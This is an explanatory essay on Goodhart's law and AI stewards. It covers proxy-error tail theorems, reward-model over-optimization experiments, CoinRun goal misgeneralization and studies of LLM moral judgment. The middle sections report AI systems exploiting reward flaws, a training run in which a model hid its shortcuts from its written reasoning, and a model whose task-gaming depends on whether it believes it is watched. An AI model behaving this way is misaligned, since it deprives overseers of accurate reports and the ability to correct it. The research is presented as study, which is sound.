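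If value and error each have a probability density proportional to e^(−√|x|), both are heavy-tailed. The lines joining equally likely states curve inwards to form a four-pointed star, and the diagonal line first touches the star at its points. For a score of 100, getting all of it from one source is about 60 times as likely as getting 50 from each. The selected state's score will therefore come almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error, with even odds.

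A small advantage for the error then makes a large difference. If typical values are half the size of typical errors, a score of 100 is about 60 times as likely to be all error as all value, and a score of 10,000 is about 10¹⁸ times as likely. In this family of distributions, high scores change from mixtures to extremes at the exponential distribution, where the circle or star becomes a diamond with straight sides.

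### Theorems 5 and 6

Kwa and colleagues prove two general results for independent V and X. Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors and has three conditions:

- V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent errors, Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) ÷ Pr(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, when the sum of two errors is enormous, it is almost always because one of them is.
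- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, so that tᵖ × Pr(V > t) ÷ Pr(X > t) approaches 0 for some p above 1.

Under these conditions, as t grows without limit,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V]

The selected states end up no better on average than states picked at random.

Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails, for which Pr(X > t + 1) ÷ Pr(X > t) approaches 0. If V has a finite average and no upper limit, then

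E[V | X + V > t] → ∞

so a strong enough search achieves any level of true value.

The difference arises because a state with true value v passes the threshold t only if its error is at least t − v. Suppose the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed. A state with V = 2 is then about twice as likely as a state with V = 0 to pass a threshold of 10, but only 6 per cent more likely to pass 100 and 0.6 per cent more likely to pass 1,000. The advantage nearly disappears at 1,000 because an error above 998 is barely more likely than one above 1,000. With a standard normal error, the state with V = 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass a threshold of 10, and its advantage grows as the threshold rises.

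If the error exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, the advantage is about 7.4 at any high threshold. Neither theorem covers this case. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses all three kinds of error when true value has an upper limit. Suppose true value V is 0 or 1 with equal probability. As selection strengthens, the average V of the selected options approaches 1 if the error is normal, levels off at about 0.73 if its tail shrinks like e⁻ˣ, and returns to 0.5 if it is heavy-tailed.

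Theorem 5 describes another case of catastrophic Goodhart, in which optimization gains nothing. It does no harm either. When X and V are independent, a higher V can only improve a state's chance of passing the threshold, so selection cannot push average true value below where it started. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimizing is useless, as in Theorem 5, and strong when it is harmful.

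### A rare error that theorems about limits miss

Both theorems concern thresholds that rise without limit, but a real optimizer stops at a finite one. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy equals V except in one state in a million, where it is 10 too high whatever V is.

| Threshold for U | Average number of draws to find one such state | Share of selected states that are overrated | Expected V |
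|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 740 | 0.07% | 3.28 |
| 4 | 31,000 | 3% | 4.10 |
| 5 | 780,000 | 78% | 1.16 |
| 6 | 1 million | 99.9% | 0.006 |
| 10 | 2 million | almost 100% | 0.80 |
| 13 | 740 million | almost 100% | 3.28 |

Selection works almost perfectly up to a threshold of 4. It breaks down between 4 and 6, because a true value above 6 occurs in about one in a billion states, while the error that inflates scores is a thousand times more common. At a threshold of 6, nearly every state that passes is an ordinary one with an inflated score.

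Expected V rises again once the threshold passes 10, because the error can never exceed 10 and even an overrated state must then have a positive true value to pass. A bounded error has the lightest possible tail, so expected V eventually rises without limit. But to bring expected V back to the 3.28 it had at a threshold of 3, the optimizer must search a million times as many states, so one that can search a few million states would do better to search only a few thousand.

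Testing on a small sample would almost certainly miss the problem, because 1,000 random states would have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including an overrated one. Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this for true values within a fixed range. If two proxies differ only in how good their top-scoring fraction δ of states is, the average results of keeping the highest-scoring of N states differ by at most N × δ times that range. A flaw in the top millionth can therefore change the average result of choosing among 1,000 states by at most 0.1 per cent of the range, but it can ruin a choice among several million.

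Conversely, a heavy-tailed error can do no visible damage over the range of selection tested. Gui and colleagues simulated errors from Student's t distributions, which are all heavy-tailed but come closer to the normal distribution as a number called the degrees of freedom increases. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value peaked and then fell before the search reached 512 candidates. With 30, it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average.

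Kwa and colleagues ran similar simulations with up to 65,536 candidates and errors that were usually half as spread out as true value. For most of the heavy-tailed errors, true value peaked between 100 and 1,000 candidates. With the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that it has no finite average, selection never produced a noticeable gain.

### Measurements of reward models

Researchers have studied the tails of reward models more than those of any other proxy. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They had each model score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by another model, Llama 7B-chat.

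Pythia's scores for random tokens were close to a normal distribution, as were Starling's scores for the texts Llama wrote. Starling's scores for random tokens could have had either a light or a heavy tail. When the researchers searched directly for sequences that Starling would rate highly, the best one scored only about 2.2, and Llama's chance of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. They concluded that these models were probably light-tailed, but could not rule out enormous scores among the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences they had not tried.

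In another experiment, they deliberately made the error heavy-tailed by adding a bonus based on how often an answer contained the word "the". Midway through training, the language model wrote sensible text that used "the" more than normal. By the end, it repeated the word over and over and earned proxy scores above a billion, despite a KL penalty meant to keep it near its original behavior.

Newer measurements show that the shape of the tail depends on which outputs are measured, so a sample of ordinary answers can miss a heavy tail that a targeted search finds. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, report that scores from widely used open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a small language model to find token sequences that a reward model would overrate,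 whether or not the sequences made sense. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a much heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As the scores rose, ratings from a second reward model improved at first and then fell.

The tail can also differ from one prompt to the next. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, examined 1,024 answers to each of 500 prompts and found that the distribution of scores near the top varied widely between prompts. They use "heavy-tailed" for scores that crowd together near a maximum, so their results do not show that errors are heavy-tailed in the usual sense. But a single tail estimate for a whole reward model could hide the prompts on which the model fails.

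These studies all measured the distribution of scores, but the theorems are about errors. Gui and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring answers were correct. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using 32 answers to each question. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, answers in the top eighth by score were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in computer programming.

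Some of the exceptions were severe. With one 7-billion-parameter Starling model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs produced a correct program 16.5 percentage points less often than choosing at random. Starling 7B was one of the models that had looked light-tailed in 2024.

Gui and colleagues then tested which measurements predicted when a smaller search would give better results. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the correctness of the top-scoring answers reached 0.98, and a model's overall accuracy at ranking answers reached 0.97. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without knowing which answers are right, reached only 0.36. We therefore learn little about whether stronger selection is safe by measuring the tail of U without knowing V.

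### When the size of the error depends on the state

Theorems 5 and 6 both assume that X and V are independent. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy finds this implausible, because people worry about Goodhart's law mainly when a proxy behaves differently in different domains. A smile on a human-looking face normally indicates a happy person, but not in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people. An expert can usually judge a plan for making AI safe well, but might judge it very badly if a superhuman author wrote it to manipulate the reader. Neither error resembles random noise added to the truth.

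Thomas and Kwa agree that independence is a strong assumption, but reply that other researchers had already modelled how pursuing one goal can damage another, for example by using up resources the other needs. They wanted to know whether optimization could fail even without such a conflict, and Theorem 5 shows that it can. Their reply works better for Theorem 5 than for Theorem 6, because a designer who relied on Theorem 6 would need independence to be true.

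They had also hoped a weaker assumption would be enough for good results, such as an error that averages zero and is light-tailed at every level of true value. Their example of a proxy that errs only when V is between −1 and 1 shows that it is not. If that error has an SD of 2, states that score above 10 have an expected true value of about 0.6. The expected value would be about 2.1 if the error were that large everywhere, so making the proxy more accurate for the best states makes the result worse.

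*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses several kinds of dependence between true value V and error X. When V and X are jointly normal, V and the proxy score U are also jointly normal. Expected true value then rises linearly with the proxy score, as in the normal model, whenever the two are positively correlated. A designer who had checked the correlation among familiar states could trust it at the extremes, provided the same joint distribution applied there.

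Their other main example has a much worse result. True value follows an exponential distribution, so its minimum is zero, and the error is heavy-tailed and depends on true value. Selecting for a high proxy score drives true value to zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

A simple model shows how this is possible. Let V have an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and let the chance that the error exceeds x be x to the power −a(1 + V), for x above 1. Worse states then have heavier-tailed errors. Among states whose error exceeds x, the average true value is

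1 ÷ (1 + a × ln x)

which falls to zero as x grows. When x is 1,000, it is about 0.07 if a is 2 and 0.03 if a is 4. The larger a makes every state's error lighter-tailed, but it also widens the difference between good and bad states, so the states that pass are more often bad ones.

Strong selection can do harm even when errors are not heavy-tailed. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on true value, very strong selection picks options at whichever true value has the largest spread. If that value is below average, selection does worse than choosing at random.

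For example, suppose half of all societies are worth 1 and half are worth −2, and the proxy multiplies the true value by a normally distributed random factor with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's correlation with true value is about 0.69. Among societies that score above 2, the good ones outnumber the bad ones by seven to one. Above 4, the two are equally common, and above 6, the bad ones outnumber the good ones by about 110 to one. A bad society can score this high only if the random factor is negative, so that its misery counts as a benefit, but its score is then twice what a good society would get from a positive factor of the same size.

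Something similar happens with real reward models. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. When they do, the higher average usually puts a correct answer first in a small sample, but the greater spread usually puts a wrong answer first in a large one.

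If both sets of scores are normal, wrong answers begin to catch up at roughly

n = exp((difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in SDs)²))

Suppose correct answers have an average score of 1 and an SD of 1, and wrong ones have an average of 0. If the wrong answers have an SD of 1.5, n is about 7. With an SD of 1.25, n is about 3,000, and with an SD of 1.1, it is about 5 × 10²¹. A difference in spread that few designers would think to measure can therefore determine whether a search of a given size is safe.

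Dependence between error and value may also explain why researchers at OpenAI had found that optimizing too hard for small reward models lowered true quality. Independent, light-tailed errors would not have this effect, so Kwa and colleagues suggest that answers with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. They offer other possible explanations, including that OpenAI's models had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested.

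### Which tail is heavier for whole societies

Nobody can draw thousands of societies at random and compare each one's proxy score with its true value, so the best available evidence is about how errors in such judgments arise.

If a judgment goes wrong through many small, independent mistakes that add together, its error will be roughly normal, though this approximation is best near the middle of the distribution and can be very poor in the tail. Mistakes about a society may also multiply. If an evaluator overestimates the number of happy minds, how happy they are and how long they will last by a factor of 10 each, they will overrate the society by a factor of 1,000. Products of many independent factors tend to be heavy-tailed.

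True value might be heavy-tailed for the same reason. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that a few uses of resources are enormously better than the rest. Theorem 5 also holds with V and X swapped, so if true value has a sufficiently heavier tail than an independent error, almost all the extra score comes from value. This requires unbounded value. If the value of a society is bounded and errors about it are not, a heavy-tailed independent error eventually cancels the gains from selection.

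Multiplicative errors can also outgrow value without reducing it. Suppose the score U is the value V times a random factor, and the logarithms of V and of the factor are independent and follow the same normal distribution with mean zero. A society that scores a million is then typically worth about 1,000, and one that scores a trillion is typically worth about a million. Error makes up at least 99.9 per cent of the score in both cases, but a steward that kept searching for higher scores would keep finding better societies.

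A researcher who helped prove the theorems expects errors to have a heavier tail than value by default. In ordinary life, measures often stop tracking what people care about, and things work mainly because someone notices and corrects the measures. AI systems that exploit flaws in their rewards also often score very high. He allows that errors might stay smaller than value if the evaluator were as capable as the system it judged and kept learning from new cases.

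Researchers could collect better evidence. Majka and El-Mhamdi end by noting that the tails of real distributions need to be measured. Governments could score thousands of local policies in advance, adopt both a random sample and the highest scorers, and compare the results years later. If the top thousandth turned out no better than the top tenth, error would account for most of the difference in their scores.

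Researchers could also search for descriptions of terrible societies that a proxy rates highly, much as Zhang and colleagues searched for meaningless text that was rated highly. Finding one would prove that the proxy has a large error, but failing to find one would be weaker evidence that it has none, partly because the people checking the descriptions might share the proxy's mistakes.

Either kind of test would mostly involve policies and societies that people already know how to judge. A steward's designers could use the results to predict its errors about a completely redesigned society only if its judgment were equally reliable there.

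## Whether learned values hold up in unfamiliar conditions

An AI system that judges familiar cases well may judge badly once conditions change. Researchers can study this distribution shift in the laboratory by training a system on a proxy and testing it against a better standard withheld from training. Their experiments have produced many failures, but in some cases slightly more varied training prevented them.

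### Optimizing for a learned judge

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the quality of a language model's answers changes as developers optimize harder for a reward model's score. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of people and called its rating of an answer the gold score. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90 per cent of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

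They then optimized for each proxy's score in two ways. One was best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. The other was reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to write high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score closely followed

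gain = d × (α − β × d)

where α measures how quickly the gold score improves at first and β how quickly the improvement wears off. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

Under this formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks. For example, if the gold score peaks when n is 54 (a divergence of 3), it returns to the original model's average when n is about 440,000 (a divergence of 12). The formula for reinforcement learning has ln d in place of the second d, so its gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Beyond these points, both formulas predict worse answers than the original model's.

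Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because normally distributed, independent errors would not have caused it. For instance, if longer answers in the training data were usually better, the proxy may reward extra length in answers that are already too long. Heavy-tailed errors are another possible cause.

Larger proxies and more data reduced the problem, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimize any sooner than one with 1.2 billion. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, but Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its proxy deliberately. The experiment also does not account for any gap between the gold score and what people want.

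Retraining the proxy on fresh feedback should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the optimization into k equal stages, and training a new proxy before each one, raises the final gold score by β × d × ln k. Going from one stage to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reviews later work which likewise found that repeated retraining slows over-optimization, but that each round helps less than the last.

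### Over-optimization in newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. Whichever of ln M and K is smaller limits the gain. Once K is larger than about ln M, optimizing harder brings no further benefit and may do harm.

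Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit for any method of using the comparisons. If gold scores are independent and normally distributed with an SD of σ, and p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given question, then

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Even if every answer is relevant (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1 million raises the limit set by the data only from 3.9 SD to 5.4 SD. The proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, so a reward model that generalizes well could in principle exceed the limit. But in the experiments, real reward models improved with more data in the same slow way.

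Over-optimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fit these results well.

Many developers now train models on checklists of criteria instead. A second language model, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models this way to answer medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they tested the models on different sets of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, graded the same answers.

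On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for the largest model peaked at 31.2 per cent after about 240 steps. By step 600 it had fallen to about 28 per cent, while the training judge's score had risen to 72 per cent. On the scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell much further, by about 22 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues could reduce the damage by ignoring a random part of each checklist at every step, so the model could not rely on a trick that satisfied one criterion. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model.

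| Questions and training method | Highest score | Average score in steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, whole checklist | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medical, about half the criteria ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Scientific, whole checklist | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Scientific, about half the criteria ignored | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The method slowed the decline but did not stop it. The stronger judge also makes mistakes, but a constant bias could not explain why the scores it gave fell while the other judge's scores rose. An error that changed along with the answers could explain this, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers, which became more uniform and formulaic.

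Better results on a fixed test do not guarantee that a reward model will stay reliable when developers train another model to earn high scores from it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes reward models that reason before scoring an answer. They do better than simpler ones on test questions, but this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, during such training. A developer who chose between two reward models by testing them on ordinary answers might therefore choose the wrong one.

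### A geometric explanation

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for over-optimization in small simulated worlds where they could calculate the true reward exactly. The worlds included grids, branching trees, and random worlds with up to 512 states. In each, they randomly chose a true reward and a second reward, then mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy strengthened.

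That percentage depends on the worlds and proxies they chose, so it is not an estimate for real AI systems. Their explanation of the fall is more general. They describe a policy by how often it leads the agent to take each action in each state. The possible policies then form a shape with flat sides, and each reward has a direction in which it rises fastest. An optimizer inside the shape can move straight in the proxy's direction, which also raises true reward if the proxy's direction and the true reward's are less than 90 degrees apart. When the optimizer reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, and true reward may then fall.

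For example, let x and y be the shares of its time that an agent spends on two tasks, so that x + y is at most 1. The proxy is U = 2x + y and the true value is V = x + 2y, so their directions are about 37 degrees apart. An optimizer that starts with an idle agent moves in the proxy's direction until x is 2/3 and y is 1/3, which raises U to 1.67 and V to 1.33. The agent then has no idle time left, so the optimizer can raise U further only by shifting time from the second task to the first. When all the time goes to the first task, U has risen to 2 and V has fallen to 1.

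Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. Designers first estimate the largest plausible angle, θ, between the proxy's direction and the true one. They stop optimizing when the proxy's gain per unit of policy change falls below sin θ times its unobstructed rate. In the example, sin θ is 0.6 and the gain drops to 0.32 of its unobstructed rate at the boundary, so the designers stop there, at the highest true value on the path.

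The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the size and type of world. This happens because the rule has to allow for every true reward within the angle θ, including ones that would have kept rising. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping would have lost a sixth of the possible value.

The guarantee fails if the real angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than θ. In the simulated worlds, the proxy was a fixed formula, so this angle stayed the same however far the optimizer went. Designers who estimate the angle for a learned proxy from familiar states cannot be sure it stays the same in states they have never examined.

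### Agents that learned a different goal

A trained system can also go wrong without any extra optimization if its surroundings change. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent earned a reward only for reaching it. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

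Both "get the coin" and "go right" fit the training levels, much as more than one exact meaning of happiness fits Alexander's ordinary examples. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent tends to learn whichever goal is easier to learn. Different parts of one agent may even learn different goals. In CoinRun, the part that chose actions learned to move right, while the part that predicted future rewards learned to value a particular location.

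An agent can collect many coins without having learned to seek them, because many lie in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.1 per cent of levels, compared with 55.5 per cent for an agent that chose at random between three ways of moving right.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar result in a maze with keys and chests, where only opening chests earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. A steward that learned its values while wealth was scarce might likewise keep accumulating it after people had all they could use.

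In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. Langosco and colleagues then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training gave it no reason to favour colour or shape, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape.

Putting the coin in a random place in only 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the CoinRun agents' failures. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), training with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This is good evidence that a system can extend a goal well beyond its training conditions.

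However, the amount of variety needed differed between tasks. Agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for the corner unless the cheese had appeared across quite a large area during training. The researchers also knew to move the coin because they had already noticed that its position and its value to the agent went together.

### Shortcuts and written reasoning

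Developers often read a model's written reasoning to check how it reached an answer, but training can make that reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

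Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's full safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common during training. If these signs are a good guide, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible to whatever assigned the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the penalty made the model less likely to mention them.

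The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. It shows a measure failing under pressure, but it doesn't show how a model behaves in an extreme state. Still, people who rewarded a steward for explanations that sound acceptable could lose one of their best ways of noticing its errors.

Bad habits learned in training do not necessarily spread. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports on two models, GPT-OSS and Kimi, that learned to exploit flaws in their training tasks. They also cheated in some new settings but ignored some obvious opportunities to do so. The effect outside programming was limited, and tests found essentially no other misaligned behavior. This should reassure anyone who feared that one training error would corrupt all of a model's values.

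*why do models task game* reports that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro exploits flaws in a task depends partly on its beliefs about who is overseeing it and how capable the grader is. Its behavior in supervised tests may therefore be a poor guide to how it would act without supervision. For a steward that nobody could check or correct, the lack of supervision would itself be an unfamiliar condition.

### How language models answer moral questions

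Language models have a much better chance than CoinRun agents of learning what people value, because they learn from a wide range of human writing, including arguments about cases nobody has experienced. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) tested 14 models on simple pairs in which one version was better than the other. The median model preferred the better version in 97 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the type of pair.

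Models can also reproduce distinctions that are harder to put into a rule. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) presented eight models with the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. Seven answered that they would pull the lever, and one declined to choose. Like most people, the models treated pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley differently, because it involves personal force and an intention to harm. These dilemmas are strange but famous, so the models' training data probably included many discussions of them.

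Less famous cases better test whether a model can apply its values to something new. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) took 2,939 everyday conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and asked four models to judge these and nearly 30,000 altered versions. A model's verdict stayed stable across the altered versions if it had judged the original consistently, and changed more often if it had not.

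This is useful evidence for the optimists, because developers can measure such wavering without knowing the right answer. They could tell a steward to consult people whenever its verdicts varied. The method would miss cases in which the steward was consistently wrong. A quarrel between flatmates also remains an ordinary case even after its details are altered, and the four models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind the best current ones.

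A model can share people's average preferences and still differ in how strongly it holds them. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), larger models have preferences close to the human average but apply them almost without exception, whereas people's answers vary. For example, if 60 per cent of people would spare one group, a model might spare it nearly every time. In a world run by one such model, the minority's view would then have almost no influence. The models' answers also depend on the language of the question.

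Models differ from people more clearly on questions where people disagree with each other. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested how models would choose between patients who need a transplant. The models were less flexible than people in combining different considerations. In several controversial cases, most models preferred an option that most people did not, and the pattern was too consistent to be random error.

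Rigid priorities could go unnoticed in easy cases and cause large errors elsewhere. Suppose a model always gives a kidney to the younger of two patients, while people weigh age against the chance that the transplant will work. The model and people agree whenever the younger patient also has the better chance. But the model would still give the kidney to a patient who is only one year younger and almost certain to die even with the transplant.

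Models from different developers also have systematically different priorities. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found this by giving twelve leading models over 300,000 scenarios that forced them to choose between values. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the same study found contradictions and ambiguities in developers' written instructions, even for models trained on the same instructions. This supports the idea that agreement in easy cases can hide different values. However, difficult cases can be familiar, such as a hospital's decision about who gets a kidney, so these results don't show whether disagreement would continue to grow as societies became stranger.

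### From laboratory tests to whole societies

In every experiment on over-optimization or CoinRun, the researchers could recognize failure using something like a gold score or the position of the coin. Designers could ask a steward to judge a completely redesigned civilization, but they would have no observed results to check its answers against. They would have to use their own judgment, which may be inconsistent about such cases.

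The over-optimization experiments are most relevant to a steward that searches for plans that a learned model of human approval rates highly. Its designers could reasonably expect true value to rise at first and then perhaps fall. But they could not predict from the experiments where the peak would be, because that depends on the proxy, the data and the search method. The experiments also do not show that the fall would be catastrophic. The medical models in the experiment by Yang and colleagues lost about three percentage points from their peak.

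The CoinRun results suggest a more hopeful approach. If a small amount of the right variety in training can teach an agent its goal, designers could train a steward on descriptions of imaginary societies that separate things usually found together, such as pleasure and friendship. People would agree about many of these societies. Where they disagreed, the steward's values would depend on whose judgments the designers used. The steward might still invent a society that separated two things nobody had thought to separate.

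In the tests of moral judgment, a model mostly chooses between options that someone else has described, so the tests do not show whether a steward making its own plans would act on the values it can state.

Researchers could look for early signs of divergence by asking separately developed models to rank described societies that become steadily less familiar. In the study of twelve models, scenarios that caused strong disagreement had 5 to 13 times as many violations of developers' instructions, so disagreement can reveal unnoticed gaps. If the rankings diverged, either some of the models would be wrong or the question would have no settled answer. Continued agreement would be encouraging but weaker evidence, since models that learn from much the same human writing may share its mistakes.

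## Whether an AI steward would push the world into unprecedented states

An AI steward's errors about unfamiliar societies do harm only if the steward creates such societies. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky's argument generally assumes that some agent will optimize extremely hard for its own goals, unless civilization collapses or people work together to prevent it. But new abilities, sheer scale and permanent choices can also lead to extreme states, even if no agent is maximizing a goal.

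### Four routes to extreme states

A maximizer pushes the world into extreme states because the highest-scoring states are usually extreme. Designers can try to prevent this with quantilizers or other limits on how hard a steward searches.

New abilities can separate things that used to go together. Until the mid-twentieth century, a person whose brain had stopped working also stopped breathing, and their heart stopped soon afterwards. Nobody had to decide which of these events was death. Mechanical ventilators then let doctors keep a patient's heart beating after all brain function had stopped. In 1968 a committee at Harvard proposed that doctors should treat such patients as dead. Most countries adopted similar rules, but some families and religious groups still reject them. This dispute arose even though the inventors of the ventilator were not maximizing anything. The ability to design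 minds might cause similar disputes about happiness, friendship and consent.

Scale can make a rare problem common. Suppose a settled star system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of falling under a cruel dictatorship. A civilization with one system would probably avoid this for a very long time, but a civilization with 10 billion systems would have about 10,000 new dictatorships a year, even if it governed each system just as carefully.

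Permanence can make an ordinary policy extreme. A ten-year ban on a technology is familiar, but no government has ever passed a ban that nobody could repeal. Forethought argues that the first settlers of space would capture essentially all the resources that will ever be available to humanity. A first-come, first-served rule might leave a few people controlling most of those resources. If everyone alive at the time received an equal share, much of the total might go to people who had no use for it or used it to do harm. Some environmentalists would object to any division, because they would want most of the universe kept as a nature reserve.

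A steward that never maximized anything could still reach extreme states through new abilities, scale or permanence. So could a civilization without a steward.

### Change without a steward

People have been moving the world into unprecedented states for more than two centuries. In 1800 the world had about a billion people, most of whom lived by farming. It now has more than eight billion, and many of them do jobs that did not exist in 1800.

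Moral views may have diverged over the same period. A Jesuit missionary and a Confucian scholar in seventeenth-century China disagreed about God, but they faced many of the same practical questions about families, debts and rulers, and often gave similar answers. Neither had to decide whether to freeze embryos or keep millions of chickens in sheds. Industrial technology turned some theoretical differences into disputes about what to do.

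The historical record is more mixed than this suggests. Europeans in the same century killed one another in large numbers over religion, without industrial technology. Industrial societies have also come to agree on some matters that earlier societies disputed or took for granted, such as whether slavery is wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that since the beginning of agriculture, most people have lived in societies that practiced such things as slavery and the subjugation of women, and that even the victims often did not see these as wrong. People can therefore agree widely in familiar conditions and still be mistaken. New abilities clearly create new moral disagreements, but nobody has shown that they do so faster than people resolve old ones.

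AI is likely to speed up these changes even if nobody appoints a steward. In *AI 2040* (2026), Larsen, Dean and colleagues recommend an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, they predict that under this agreement economic growth would roughly double every year and only 8 per cent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. About half of Americans have a paid job now. If the forecast is right, even a cautious path would lead to an unfamiliar society within about ten years.

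The world would change with or without a steward, so the fair comparison is between a world with a steward and the one people would otherwise create, not between a steward's world and the present. A steward might keep society closer to its present form, for example by preventing an arms race. Without a steward, however, people with many different values would make the changes, and they could often reverse the ones that went badly.

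### A steward that only keeps the peace

"Handoverism" is a recent name for the view that people should give AI systems control of humanity's future, or inevitably will. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, Scott Alexander distinguishes this from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. Handoverists put human interests first but think aligned AI control may serve them best, which Alexander finds plausible.

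He describes several versions, which differ greatly in how much an AI system would decide. In the version called "God", people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI system is fully aligned and then tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit" (quoted in Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*). Another version is called "Night Watchman". In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and leaves their other choices to them.

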